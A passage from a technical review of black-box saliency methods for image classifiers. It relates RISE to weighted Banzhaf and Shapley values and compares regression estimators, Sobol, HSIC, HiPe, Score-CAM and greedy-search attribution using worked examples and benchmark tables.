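φ<sub>*i*</sub> = 1/*n* · Σ<sub>*S*</sub> ( *u*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *u*(*S*) ) / C(*n* − 1, |*S*|)

Another way to compute a cell's Shapley value is to reveal the cells one at a time in random order. The value is the average change in the score when that cell appears, over all possible orders.

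On a 7 by 7 grid, sets of 14 to 34 visible cells carry more than 99% of the weight in the Banzhaf value but 43% in the Shapley value. The Shapley value gives a cell's effect when every other cell is hidden as much weight as its average effect when 24 others are visible.

The fill is part of the game because it helps determine *u*(*S*). Sarpong and Commey say that the choice of *u* is often the most consequential one in Shapley-based methods.

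### The identity

Let *a*<sub>*i*</sub> be the RISE value of cell *i*, which is the mean score when the cell is visible. *Explaining by Removing* points out that the Banzhaf value also uses the mean score when the cell is hidden, which RISE disregards. Leaving out this second mean does not change the ranking of the cells if they are independent.

Let *b*<sub>*i*</sub> be the mean score when the cell is hidden and *ū* the mean score over all masks. The cell is visible with probability *p*, so

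*ū* = *p* · *a*<sub>*i*</sub> + (1 − *p*) · *b*<sub>*i*</sub>

Rearranging gives

*a*<sub>*i*</sub> = *ū* + (1 − *p*) · ( *a*<sub>*i*</sub> − *b*<sub>*i*</sub> )

When the cells are independent, the other cells follow the same distribution whether cell *i* is visible or hidden. The difference *a*<sub>*i*</sub> − *b*<sub>*i*</sub> is then the average marginal contribution of the cell when each other cell is visible with probability *p*, which is the weighted Banzhaf value. Therefore

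*a*<sub>*i*</sub> = *ū* + (1 − *p*) · ψ<sub>*i*</sub>(*p*)

Neither *ū* nor 1 − *p* depends on the cell, so RISE ranks the cells as the weighted Banzhaf value does. Debiased RISE, which subtracts *b*<sub>*i*</sub> from *a*<sub>*i*</sub>, is the weighted Banzhaf value. In the four-cell image with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the mean score is 0.5 and cell A has a Banzhaf value of 0.8, so RISE gives it 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.8 = 0.9.

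The last step fails if the cells are not masked independently, as with the masks Sakowicz tried, which always show the same number of cells. Suppose every mask of the four-cell image shows exactly two. When B is visible, A is visible a third of the time, and when B is hidden, A is visible two thirds of the time. The average score is therefore 0.37 with B visible and 0.63 with B hidden. B gets a difference of −0.27, although the model ignores it.

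### Soft edges and random shifts

RISE's actual masks have soft edges and a randomly shifted grid, so the players in the game are the grid cells rather than individual pixels. For any fixed grid position, the masked image depends only on which cells are on, and each cell that is on reveals a soft-edged spot of the image.

A pixel's mask value is a weighted average of the values of the nearest cells, with weights *w*<sub>*c*</sub>(λ) that add up to 1. Since the RISE formula multiplies each score by the mask value and adds up the results, the pixel's saliency is the same weighted average of the cells' saliencies:

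*S*(λ) = *ū* + (1 − *p*) · Σ<sub>*c*</sub> *w*<sub>*c*</sub>(λ) · ψ<sub>*c*</sub>(*p*)

The finished map is the average of this expression over all positions of the grid. The identity therefore still holds, but for a blurred map of weighted Banzhaf values. Because of the blur, an irrelevant pixel next to a strongly relevant cell can rank above a weakly relevant pixel elsewhere.

The formula also explains why a one-pixel feature has low contrast. If the score rises linearly with that pixel's brightness, each cell's Banzhaf value is proportional to the cell's weight at the pixel, and the blending multiplies by the same weight again. The squared weights sum to 4/9 on average, so a contrast of 0.4 falls to about 0.18.

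### Averaging over the keep probability

The Shapley value is the average of the weighted Banzhaf value over all keep probabilities from 0 to 1:

φ<sub>*i*</sub> = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> ψ<sub>*i*</sub>(*p*) d*p*

To see why, we can give each cell an independent arrival time, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and reveal the cells in that order. All orders are equally likely, so a cell's average effect on arrival is its Shapley value. If the cell arrives at time *p*, each other cell has already arrived with probability *p*, independently of the rest, so the average effect is ψ<sub>*i*</sub>(*p*). Averaging this over all *p* from 0 to 1 therefore gives the Shapley value.

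Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026), in *ShapleyOG*, credit this formula to a 1972 paper by Owen. Li and Yu (2024), in *One Sample Fits All*, use a more general version, in which varying the distribution over *p* gives a family of values. A uniform distribution gives the Shapley value, and a distribution concentrated on a single *p* gives the weighted Banzhaf value.

At *p* = 1 every other cell is visible, and a cell's value is the drop in score when it alone is hidden. Zeiler and Fergus measured this with their sliding square. *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) groups Zeiler and Fergus's method with RISE and LIME for images because all three explain the same kind of score and remove pixels in much the same way. They differ in how they summarise the results.

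In the image of five goldfish, a fish raises the score by 0.8 if the other four are hidden and has no effect otherwise, so its weighted Banzhaf value is 0.8 · (1 − *p*)<sup>4</sup>. For the Shapley value, the first fish to appear gets the whole rise of 0.8. Each fish is first in a fifth of the orders, so each gets 0.16.

| Value | Each fish | All five fish |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted Banzhaf, *p* = 0.1 | 0.525 | 2.62 |
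| Weighted Banzhaf, *p* = 0.3 | 0.192 | 0.96 |
| Banzhaf, *p* = 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.25 |
| Shapley | 0.160 | 0.80 |

The choice of *p* can also change the ranking. Suppose a piece of coral in a sixth cell adds 0.08 to the score whatever else is visible, so its value is 0.08 by every measure in the table. RISE ranks the coral above every fish at *p* = ½. At *p* = 0.4, each fish has a value of 0.10 and ranks above the coral, as it does under the Shapley value. A user who sees only the map for *p* = ½ could conclude that the classifier recognises goldfish mainly by the coral.

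A program can approximate the integral by making debiased maps at several keep probabilities and averaging them. For the goldfish, three maps are enough. At *p* = 0.113, 0.5 and 0.887, with weights of 5/18, 8/18 and 5/18, the average is exactly 0.16, apart from sampling noise. These are the points and weights of Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard way to compute integrals. With 49 cells, an exact answer can take up to 25 keep probabilities, though a few should come close if the values change smoothly with *p*.

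### When the shares do not add up

The Shapley values of all the cells add up to the score on the whole image minus the score on the fill alone, a property game theorists call efficiency. A user can therefore say that each goldfish accounts for a fifth of the rise from 0.1 to 0.9. Banzhaf values cannot be read as shares in this way. At *p* = ½ the values of the five fish add up to 0.25, so a reader who treated them as shares would conclude that most of the evidence was elsewhere. At *p* = 0.1 they add up to more than three times the whole rise.

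Rescaling the Banzhaf values to add up to the full rise in the score does not solve this, because it can overstate a region's effect. With the coral in the picture, the values add up to 0.33 and the full rise is 0.88. Multiplying every value by 0.88/0.33 gives the coral 0.21, although it never adds more than 0.08 to the score.

Efficiency matters for reporting what share of the score a region accounts for, or for comparing such shares between images. Many other uses may not need it. In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia (2022) assign values to training examples and argue that many applications need only the ranking, which stays the same if all the values are multiplied by a positive number. The usual tests of saliency maps also need only the ranking.

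The Banzhaf value has a different property, 2-efficiency, which means that if two players merge into one, the merged player's value is the sum of their separate values. Suppose a coarser grid puts two of the goldfish in one cell. That cell's Banzhaf value is 0.10, twice the 0.05 of a single fish. Its Shapley value is 0.20, less than the two fish's combined 0.32 before the merger. Since the borders between cells are arbitrary, 2-efficiency is a point in favour of the Banzhaf value. However, the property holds only at *p* = ½ and covers only the merged pair. The other three fish each go from 0.05 to 0.10, because there are now fewer other cells containing fish.

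*Explaining by Removing* considers the Shapley value the most complete summary, but accepts that the choice between the two kinds of efficiency may depend on the use. For some models, neither value helps. For example, if the score is high only when exactly one of two cells is visible, the Shapley and Banzhaf values are zero for both cells.

Wang and Jia also argue that the Banzhaf value gives a more stable ranking when the payoffs are noisy. Their payoff was the accuracy of a neural network trained on a subset of the data, and this accuracy varies between training runs. For 20 images from the CIFAR-10 dataset, the average rank correlation between runs was 0.856 for the Banzhaf value and 0.038 for the Shapley value. This advantage probably matters little for saliency maps, because a trained classifier normally gives the same image the same score every time.

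### Using every score for every cell

The simplest way to estimate a cell's Banzhaf value is to draw a random set of the other cells, run the model with and without the cell, and average the differences over many draws. Each pair of runs provides information about only one cell. Permutation sampling, a common method for Shapley values, reveals the cells in random order and credits each change in score to the cell just revealed. Each ordering of 49 cells takes 50 runs and gives one difference per cell, so 4,000 runs give only 80 differences per cell.

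RISE uses every score in the estimate for every cell, which Wang and Jia call maximum sample reuse. Their estimator for the Banzhaf value subtracts the average score of the masks that hide a player from the average score of the masks that show it. This is debiased RISE at *p* = ½, with each sum divided by the actual number of masks in it. They prove a bound on the number of runs needed that is smaller than the bound for plain sampling by a factor of *n*.

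For the five goldfish on a 49-cell grid, 4,000 runs are enough for about 41 pairs per cell with plain sampling. The typical error in a fish's value is 0.030, compared with a true value of 0.050, and there is a 7% chance that none of the pairs for a given fish shows any effect. Sample reuse lowers the error to about 0.004, but it leaves an error of that size in the empty cells too. Plain sampling gives those cells exactly zero, because hiding an empty cell never changes the score.

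Wang and Jia write that only the Banzhaf value can be estimated as a simple difference between two averages. The identity above shows that the weighted Banzhaf value can also be estimated this way, at any *p*. The Shapley value cannot, whatever the distribution of the masks. The difference between the two averages is a fixed weighting of marginal contributions only if the weight of a set changes by the same factor with every cell added to it. The weighted Banzhaf weights change by a constant factor of *p* / (1 − *p*), but the Shapley weights have no constant factor. An estimator of the Shapley value therefore has to treat masks differently according to how many cells they show.

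### Fitting a regression instead of averaging

With sample reuse, a cell's estimate depends partly on which other cells happened to be visible with it. In the four-cell image, the four sampled masks show A and B; A and C; B alone; and A, B and D. Suppose a fifth mask shows D alone and scores 0.1. A program can either compute the differences between averages or fit a linear regression, which finds the constant and the contribution from each cell that best predict the five scores.

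| Cell | Exact Banzhaf value | Difference between averages | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B | 0 | 0.13 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| D | 0 | −0.13 | 0 |

The average assigns part of A's effect to C, while the regression uses the other masks to attribute the score to A alone.

KernelSHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, uses regression to estimate Shapley values. It fits a linear model to the scores, requires the contributions to add up to the full rise, and weights each mask that shows *s* cells by

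(*n* − 1) / ( C(*n*, *s*) · *s* · (*n* − *s*) )

With these weights, a regression on all possible masks gives exactly the Shapley values. The program uses a sample of them. If it draws masks in proportion to their weights on a 49-cell grid, about 23% show only one cell or hide only one. RISE at *p* = ½ almost never draws such a mask.

*Kernel Banzhaf* (Liu, Witter and colleagues, 2024) does the same for the Banzhaf value. Its regression codes a visible feature as ½ and a hidden one as −½, and weights all masks equally. Across all 2<sup>*n*</sup> masks, features are visible independently of one another, so regression and the difference between averages give the same result. In a random sample, some features appear together more often than independence implies, and regression corrects for this.

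Kernel Banzhaf runs each mask and its complement, which shows what the mask hides. Rundel and colleagues explain that the Shapley value depends only on the difference between each mask's score and its complement's. The same is true of the Banzhaf value at *p* = ½.

Liu and colleagues tested the estimators on eight tabular datasets with between 8 and 241 features. They used decision-tree models, for which a program can compute exact Banzhaf values quickly. Each estimator got 20 model runs per feature, and they repeated each test 50 times. The error is the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the squared true values. These are the medians for four of the datasets:

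| Dataset | Features | Plain sampling | Sample reuse | Kernel Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 0.0173 | 0.0368 | 0.0006 |
| German Credit | 20 | 0.0158 | 0.0511 | 0.0009 |
| Communities and Crime | 101 | 0.0123 | 0.0547 | 0.0008 |
| TUANDROMD | 241 | 0.0155 | 0.0553 | 0.0012 |

Sample reuse did worse than plain sampling on all eight datasets, despite its better theoretical bound. This is probably because these models are nearly additive, meaning each feature contributes about the same amount whatever the others do. In a perfectly additive model, plain sampling has no noise because every difference for a feature is the same, while sample reuse has a relative squared error of (*n* − 1) divided by the number of runs, which is just under 0.05 at 20 runs per feature. The figures in the table are close to this, so nearly all of the error in sample reuse came from the contributions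 of other features, which regression removes.

By the same formula, the estimate for an additive image model with a 7 by 7 grid and 4,000 hard-edged masks would have a relative squared error of 0.012, or an error of about 11% of the size of the values. Regression helps less when the model is far from additive. Image classifiers often are, for example when any one of five fish in an image is enough for the classifier to recognize the class.

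### How much regression would help RISE

A user of RISE can fit a regression to the scores it has already computed. Li and Yu cite a 2011 result by Marichal and Mathonet which implies that an ordinary linear regression on independent masks estimates the weighted Banzhaf value for whatever *p* was used to generate the masks. Multiplying the coefficients by 1 − *p* and adding the mean score converts them to RISE values.

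The benefit of regression depends on how well a linear model predicts the score. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that averages and regressions have the same kind of leading error. Each estimator behaves as if it subtracted an approximation of the score, called a surrogate, before averaging, and its error depends on the difference between the score and the surrogate. The surrogate is zero in the plain RISE formula, a constant when the mean score is subtracted, and a sum of contributions from the visible cells in regression.

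For hard-edged masks, the noise variance in the difference between two irrelevant cells is proportional to the mean square of the unexplained part of the score:

| Surrogate | Four cells, *p* = 0.5 | Goldfish, *p* = 0.5 | Goldfish, *p* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.410 | 0.785 | 0.338 |
| Constant | 0.160 | 0.019 | 0.155 |
| Additive | 0 | 0.016 | 0.031 |

In the four-cell image, regression removes all the noise. For the goldfish at *p* = ½, subtracting the mean gives nearly all the improvement, and regression reduces the typical error by only another 8%. At *p* = 0.1, where most masks show at most one fish, the score is much closer to additive and regression reduces the error by 55%.

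More flexible surrogates can give more accurate estimates. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, fit a model to the scores, compute its Shapley or Banzhaf values exactly, and estimate only the remainder by sample reuse. On eight tabular datasets with 40 runs per feature, the average relative squared error for Shapley values was 0.0015 for permutation sampling, 0.0009 for KernelSHAP and 0.0001 for their method with decision-tree surrogates. The trees need enough runs to learn from, and with very few, KernelSHAP was more accurate.

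An average works with masks of any shape, but all of these regressions need a fixed list of features, which RISE's random shifts don't provide. Each of the grid's thousand or so positions defines a new set of cells, so 4,000 masks provide only about four per position. To use regression, a user has to fix the grid, which can leave its lines visible in the map, or divide the image in some other fixed way.

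### LIME as a regression on similar masks

LIME uses a fixed division of the image into superpixels, and it differs from RISE mainly in fitting a linear model instead of averaging. *Explaining by Removing* shows that if LIME weights all masks equally and applies no regularisation (a penalty on large coefficients), its coefficients approach the Banzhaf values of the superpixels as the number of masks grows. They approach the Shapley values if LIME uses KernelSHAP's weights instead. LIME on a fixed square grid with equal weights would therefore rank the cells the same way as hard-edged RISE at *p* = ½, given enough masks.

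In practice, LIME gives more weight to images with fewer hidden superpixels. If the weight fell by a constant factor with each hidden superpixel, this would be equivalent to raising the keep probability. With a factor of one half, for example, masks drawn at *p* = ½ would give the weighted Banzhaf value at *p* = ⅔. LIME's actual weights follow a different formula but have a similar effect, which makes duplicates such as the five goldfish harder to detect.

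Regularisation can leave the ranking largely unchanged. Li and Yu show that when the weights match those of a weighted Banzhaf value, a penalty on the squared coefficients shrinks them all by the same factor. A penalty on their absolute values moves each coefficient towards zero by the same amount and sets the smallest ones to exactly zero. Both results are for a regression on all possible masks, so the effects may differ with a small sample.

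### One set of masks for every value

Since the ranking can depend on *p*, a user might want to compare several values without running the model again. Li and Yu's one-sample-fits-all estimator makes this possible by keeping separate averages for masks with different numbers of visible cells:

value of *i* = Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *m*<sub>*s*</sub> · ( average score of masks that show *i* and *s* − 1 other cells − average score of masks that hide *i* and show *s* − 1 other cells )

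The weights *m*<sub>*s*</sub> add up to 1 and are the only part of the estimate that depends on which value is being estimated. For the Shapley value, each weight is 1/*n*. For the weighted Banzhaf value, *m*<sub>*s*</sub> is the probability that exactly *s* − 1 of the other *n* − 1 cells are visible. The program runs every mask that shows none, one, all or all but one of the cells, which takes 100 runs for 49 cells. It samples the remaining sizes with probability proportional to 1 / √(*s*(*n* − *s*)), so very small and very large sets come up more often than in RISE.

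Li and Yu tested the estimator on small neural networks, with 24 training examples as the players and 20,000 evaluations per player, and on artificial games with 64 to 256 players and 2,000 evaluations per player. Over 30 random seeds, it was the most accurate of the estimators that can produce every value from a single sample, for all 18 values they tried.

These budgets are far larger than those for a typical saliency map. On a 49-cell grid, 2,000 runs per cell would be 98,000 runs. Witter and colleagues found much larger errors at 40 runs per feature, which would be 1,960 runs on that grid. On their datasets with at least 30 features, the estimator's mean relative squared error was 0.060 for Shapley values and 0.053 for Banzhaf values, compared with 0.0003 and 0.0001 for their own method with a linear surrogate. One-sample-fits-all still averages raw scores, so the other features' contributions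 add noise to its estimates. It also divides the sample among many set sizes.

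## Methods that need fewer model calls

Most of RISE's computation goes into running the model thousands of times for each map. In *Believe The HiPe*, Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison (2021) point out that Petsiuk and colleagues themselves called for later work to use fewer, intelligently chosen masks. Fitting a regression to the scores can reduce the number of masks needed without changing what the map estimates. Most other methods that reduce the number of masks also change what the map estimates.

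### Sobol attribution

Sobol attribution measures how much of the variation in the score involves each cell. Its indices come from sensitivity analysis, which studies which inputs of a simulation affect its output most. Thomas Fel, Rémi Cadène and colleagues applied them to images in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*. Their total index for cell *i* is

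*T*<sub>*i*</sub> = E( Var( *f* | all cells except *i* ) ) / Var( *f* )

The numerator is the variance of the score when only cell *i* varies, averaged over all settings of the other cells. An index of 0 means that the cell never affects the score.

For on/off masks, the index has a simple relation to the Banzhaf value. If *D* is the cell's marginal contribution, the index is

*T*<sub>*i*</sub> = *p*(1 − *p*) · E( *D*<sup>2</sup> ) / Var( *f* )

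The weighted Banzhaf value is the average of *D*, while the total index uses the average of *D*², so positive and negative effects do not cancel. For example, if the score is high only when exactly one of two cells is visible, then at *p* = ½ both cells have a Banzhaf value of 0 but a total index of 1.

Squaring also gives more weight to rare but large effects. In the picture of five goldfish and a piece of coral, RISE ranks the coral first at *p* = ½ because the coral adds 0.08 on average and each fish adds 0.05. But each fish adds 0.8 one time in 16, so its mean squared effect is 0.04, compared with 0.0064 for the coral. Sobol attribution therefore ranks every fish above the coral.

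The index doesn't show whether a cell raises or lowers the score. In the picture with a dog and a cat, the dog raises the probability of "dog" by 0.4 and the cat lowers it by 0.4, so the two cells get the same index. Fel and colleagues offer a signed version, which hides each cell in turn, leaving the rest of the image visible, and makes the index negative if the score rises.

The sampling works as follows:

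1. **Draw pairs of masks.** Take *N* pairs, *A*<sub>*j*</sub> and *B*<sub>*j*</sub>, from an evenly spread, quasi-random sequence. Each cell gets a brightness anywhere between 0 and 1.
2. **Swap one cell at a time.** For each cell *i*, copy every mask *A*<sub>*j*</sub> but take the value of cell *i* from *B*<sub>*j*</sub>. Call the result *C*<sub>*ij*</sub>.
3. **Compare the scores.** Writing *f*(*A*<sub>*j*</sub>) for the score under mask *A*<sub>*j*</sub>, and *V* for the variance of these scores, compute

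*T*<sub>*i*</sub> ≈ 1 / (2*NV*) · Σ<sub>*j*</sub> ( *f*(*A*<sub>*j*</sub>) − *f*(*C*<sub>*ij*</sub>) )<sup>2</sup>

The 2 appears because the squared difference between two independent draws averages twice their variance. With *N* pairs and *d* cells, the design takes *N*(*d* + 2) model calls. Fel and colleagues used 32 pairs and an 11 by 11 grid, for a total of 3,936 calls.

In 2021, this method took 6.4 seconds to produce a map on one GPU, about half the 13.2 seconds RISE took with 8,000 masks. With ResNet50, its pointing accuracy was 89.6% on VOC and 57.3% on COCO, a larger set of everyday scenes, compared with 86.4% and 54.7% for RISE. Its deletion score on ImageNet, where lower is better, was slightly better than that of RISE on all four networks tested, for example 0.121 against 0.127 on ResNet50V2. With only 1,968 model runs the score was still 0.123, but with 492 it rose to 0.151.

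RISE scored far higher on insertion, with 0.546 against 0.370 on ResNet50V2. Fel and colleagues put this result in their supplement, arguing that insertion tests the model on images far from the original. The objection is reasonable, but it applies to every method compared, and the gap was large on all four networks.

The design is weak in that each cell's index depends on only 32 comparisons, while RISE uses every score for every cell. With independent on/off masks at *p* = ½, there is a 36% chance that none of the 32 comparisons shows any effect of a given goldfish.

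Fel and colleagues argue that interactions between cells matter because a first-order index, which leaves them out, had a deletion score of 0.170 on ResNet50V2 instead of 0.121. Much of that gap is probably noise from the small sample, since the first-order estimator subtracts two variances that are often nearly equal. For on/off masks, the first-order index ranks cells by the size of their weighted Banzhaf value. RISE estimates the same value, with its sign, yet scored 0.127.

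### HSIC attribution

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures whether two quantities are statistically dependent. In *Making Sense of Dependence*, Paul Novello, Thomas Fel and David Vigouroux use it to measure the dependence between a cell's visibility and the model's score. Their masks turn cells on or off on a 7 by 7 grid with *p* = ½, and their sampling scheme shows each cell in almost exactly half of the masks.

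For each cell, the program builds two tables that compare every mask with every other. An entry in the first table, *K*, is 1 if masks *a* and *b* treat the cell the same way and 0 if they do not. An entry in the second, *L*, measures how close the two scores are:

*L*<sub>*ab*</sub> = exp( −(*f*<sub>*a*</sub> − *f*<sub>*b*</sub>)<sup>2</sup> / (2σ<sup>2</sup>) )

where σ is the median score. The estimate from *N* masks is

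HSIC<sub>*i*</sub> ≈ 1 / (*N* − 1)<sup>2</sup> · tr( *K* *H* *L* *H* )

Here *H* is the identity matrix with 1/*N* subtracted from every entry, tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and multiplying by *H* removes the row and column averages. The result is large if masks that have the same value at the cell also tend to have similar scores.

In effect, HSIC compares the distribution of scores when the cell is visible with the distribution when it is hidden, while debiased RISE compares only the averages. Suppose the score is always 0.5 when a cell is hidden, and is 0.1 or 0.9 equally often when it is visible. Both averages are 0.5, so debiased RISE gives this cell zero, but HSIC gives it a positive value. Like the total Sobol index, HSIC doesn't show whether a cell raises or lowers the score, so the dog and the cat again get the same value. But it ranks the coral above the fish, as RISE does.

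Novello and colleagues tested the methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs in 2022. These are the results for two of their four networks, with the time per map on ResNet50:

| Method | Deletion, ResNet50 | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, ResNet50 | Insertion, VGG16 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.114 | 0.106 | 0.554 | 0.485 | 8.4 |
| Sobol | 0.121 | 0.109 | 0.370 | 0.313 | 5.3 |
| HSIC, 764 masks | 0.106 | 0.100 | 0.470 | 0.387 | 1.0 |
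| HSIC, 1,536 masks | 0.105 | 0.099 | 0.481 | 0.395 | 1.7 |

With 764 masks, HSIC was more than eight times as fast as RISE, and with 1,536 it was five times as fast. It had the best deletion scores of the black-box methods on all four networks, and RISE had the best insertion scores. A third measure was the correlation between the saliency of random sets of pixels and the fall in score when those pixels are removed. Most differences between the three methods on this measure were within the margin of error.

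In this table RISE also beats Sobol attribution on deletion, which reverses the 2021 result. The Sobol scores match the earlier paper's to the third decimal, although that paper used 2,000 photographs, so Novello and colleagues probably copied them from it. Sobol attribution's earlier lead disappeared when another team reran RISE, so the difference is too small to show that either method is more faithful.

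Novello and colleagues suggest that sharp maps tend to score better on deletion, and spread-out maps on insertion. When they changed HSIC's grid from 6 by 6 to 10 by 10 on MobileNetV2, the deletion score improved from 0.097 to 0.090 and the insertion score worsened from 0.402 to 0.340. Grid size may therefore explain part of the difference between Sobol attribution, which uses 121 cells, and the other two methods, which use 49.

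RISE may be able to achieve some of HSIC's saving too. HSIC's formula removes averages, while both papers ran RISE without subtracting the mean score. In the goldfish example, subtracting the mean was enough on its own to cut the number of masks needed from 251,000 to 6,200. RISE can also run with fewer masks than its default. In Sakowicz's tests, going from 4,000 masks to 1,000 worsened its deletion score by only about 8%. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same number of masks and subtract the mean in RISE.

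### Pairs of cells

HSIC can also measure whether two cells matter in combination. The program computes HSIC for the two cells jointly and subtracts the value for each cell alone:

HSIC<sub>*i*×*j*</sub> = HSIC<sub>(*i*, *j*)</sub> − HSIC<sub>*i*</sub> − HSIC<sub>*j*</sub>

Novello and colleagues prove that the remainder contains no trace of the two cells' separate effects if *p* = ½ and each entry in the joint table is a product of two factors, one per cell. A factor is 1.5 if the two masks agree about that cell and 0.5 if they disagree. Most other ways of comparing masks would leave traces of the separate effects. With these factors, the remainder compares the scores of masks that show both cells or neither with the scores of masks that show exactly one.

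Computing HSIC for pairs of cells detects an interaction in which the score depends on exactly one of two cells being visible. Each cell alone has an HSIC of zero, because the distribution of scores is the same whether that cell is visible or hidden, but the pair has a positive HSIC. The total Sobol index shows that both cells matter, but not which cells interact.

In a photograph of a puma, the strongest interaction was between the left and right whiskers. It scored 9.2, while the most important single cell, which covered the eye and forehead, scored 8.2. Scoring pairs requires no extra runs of the model, but a 7 by 7 grid has 1,176 pairs, and the largest of so many noisy values will be high partly by chance. Novello and colleagues also chose the photographs to illustrate interactions, since not all images show significant ones. Repeating the calculation with fresh masks would show whether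 the whiskers still have the highest score.

### Choosing each mask from earlier scores

RISE, Sobol attribution and HSIC use as many model calls on the background as on the object. Adaptive methods use the first scores to select which regions to test next.

Hierarchical perturbation (HiPe), from Cooper and colleagues, starts with large blocks. It divides a 224-pixel image into an 8 by 8 grid and replaces each overlapping block of 2 by 2 cells with that block's average colour. If the score falls, HiPe adds the size of the drop to the block's saliency. It keeps only the blocks that reach the midpoint between the lowest and highest values in the map, divides them into smaller blocks, and repeats.

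On COCO, HiPe took 0.94 seconds per map, compared with 25.87 for RISE. HiPe was slightly worse on pointing accuracy (54.6% against 55.6%) and deletion (0.43 against 0.40, where lower is better), but better on insertion (0.68 against 0.65). HiPe uses no random masks, so two runs give the same map.

HiPe estimates the effect of hiding one region of an otherwise complete picture, which is close to a weighted Banzhaf value at *p* = 1. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that it can therefore miss regions that matter only in combination. With the five goldfish, hiding a block changes nothing unless it covers all of them, so the map stays blank. HiPe also loses its speed, because every block ties for the highest value and the program discards none.

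Mokuwe, Burke and Bosman (2020), in *Black-Box Saliency Map Generation Using Bayesian Optimisation*, also hide one square at a time, but use a Gaussian process to choose its position and size. This statistical model predicts the fall in score for untried squares and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The program tries the square with the largest expected improvement over the biggest fall so far, updates the Gaussian process and continues for 200 runs. The final predictions form the map. Trying every position with all eight sizes would take 401,408 runs.

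On 500 ImageNet photographs, these maps placed more of their saliency inside the object's bounding box than maps made with a sliding square did. Mokuwe and colleagues did not compare them with RISE. The search focuses on finding one maximum, so values in less promising parts of the map are mostly interpolated. The time needed to fit the Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of model runs, so the method is unsuitable for thousands of masks.

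### Masks from the network's activations

Score-CAM (2020) replaces random masks with activation maps from a convolutional layer of the network. Each map shows where in the image one learned feature is present. Score-CAM enlarges each map to the size of the image, rescales it to run from 0 to 1, and uses it as a mask. It then runs the model on each masked image and adds up the activation maps, weighting each by the model's score for the corresponding masked image.

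Score-CAM runs the model once per activation map, which means 512 runs for the last convolutional layer of VGG16 and 2,048 for ResNet50's. The masks follow shapes that the network responds to, so few are wasted. But making them requires access to the network's activations, so *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classes Score-CAM as a white-box method. Score-CAM also does not estimate a cell's average effect over random subsets. A region can be salient only if it is active in the chosen layer, and the result depends on which layer the user picks.

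### Comparisons from 2026

By 2026, HSIC's advantage over RISE in fidelity looked doubtful. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, using ResNet-101 and CLIP RN101, a network trained to match images with text. For each network, they applied three measures to one set of correctly classified images and two sets of failures. RISE scored better in 16 of the 18 comparisons, mostly by small margins. They did not test Sobol attribution.

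Both methods were far behind a greedy search. This search divides the image into about 64 superpixels and builds up a ranking one region at a time. At each step it tries every remaining region and keeps the one that most improves the result, counting both the score with only the selected regions visible and the fall in score when they are hidden. With 64 regions this means 2,080 trials of two runs each, or 4,160 runs. PhaseWin saves runs by discarding regions whose gain is well below that of the best one and rechecking only the promising ones. These are the results for ResNet-101 on correctly classified images:

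| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.622 | 0.248 | not listed |
| HSIC | 0.625 | 0.227 | not listed |
| PhaseWin | 0.804 | 0.148 | 1,750 |
| Greedy search | 0.841 | 0.130 | 4,080 |
| TRACE, then greedy search | 0.848 | 0.142 | 3,730 |

The greedy search picks regions by nearly the same quantities that insertion and deletion measure, so a large lead on these tests is expected. Its ranking shows which regions are enough for the model's answer, but it can leave out others that would have worked equally well. With the five goldfish, the first fish selected raises the score to 0.9 and the next adds nothing, so the remaining fish rank equal with empty water.

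Of these methods, TRACE, the new one in the comparison, is the most like RISE with smarter sampling. It draws 32 random masks that each show eight regions, keeps the seven masks with the highest scores, and makes their regions more likely to appear in the next draw. After five rounds, or 160 model runs, it returns the best mask found. The regions it chooses depend heavily on mask size. When Gu, Wang and colleagues set the size to four regions instead of eight, on average only 43% of the chosen regions were among the top four of the larger mask.

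### Cost per image

| Method | Model runs per image | Access | Quantity estimated | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 4,000 to 8,000 | Black-box | Average score when a cell is visible | Noise from raw scores |
| Sobol | 3,936 | Black-box | Share of the score's variance that involves a cell | No sign; few comparisons per cell |
| HSIC | 764 or 1,536 | Black-box | Dependence between a cell's visibility and the score | No sign; single-cell values can miss interactions |
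| HiPe | Varies with the image | Black-box | Fall in score when one block is hidden | Misses duplicates and joint effects |
| Bayesian optimisation | 200 | Black-box | Predicted fall in score when one square is hidden | Poor detail away from the maximum |
| Score-CAM | One per activation map | White-box | Activation maps weighted by their scores as masks | Depends on the layer |
| Greedy search | About 4,080 | Black-box | Order in which regions best build up the score | Duplicates rank low |
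| PhaseWin | About 1,750 | Black-box | Approximation to the greedy order | Duplicates rank low |
| TRACE | 160 | Black-box | Best set of a fixed size found | User must choose the size |

The number of runs matters most to a customer who pays for each query. With many processors, the waiting time also depends on whether the runs can happen at the same time. Sarpong and Commey call RISE "embarrassingly parallel", since no mask depends on the score of another, and the same is true of Sobol attribution and HSIC. TRACE has to wait for scores five times and Bayesian optimisation after every run, so RISE could finish first on a large enough cluster despite needing 40 times as many runs.

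For very large microscope images, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* suggests coarser versions of RISE to balance running time and fidelity. These versions need fewer masks but produce less detailed maps.

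## Explaining object detectors

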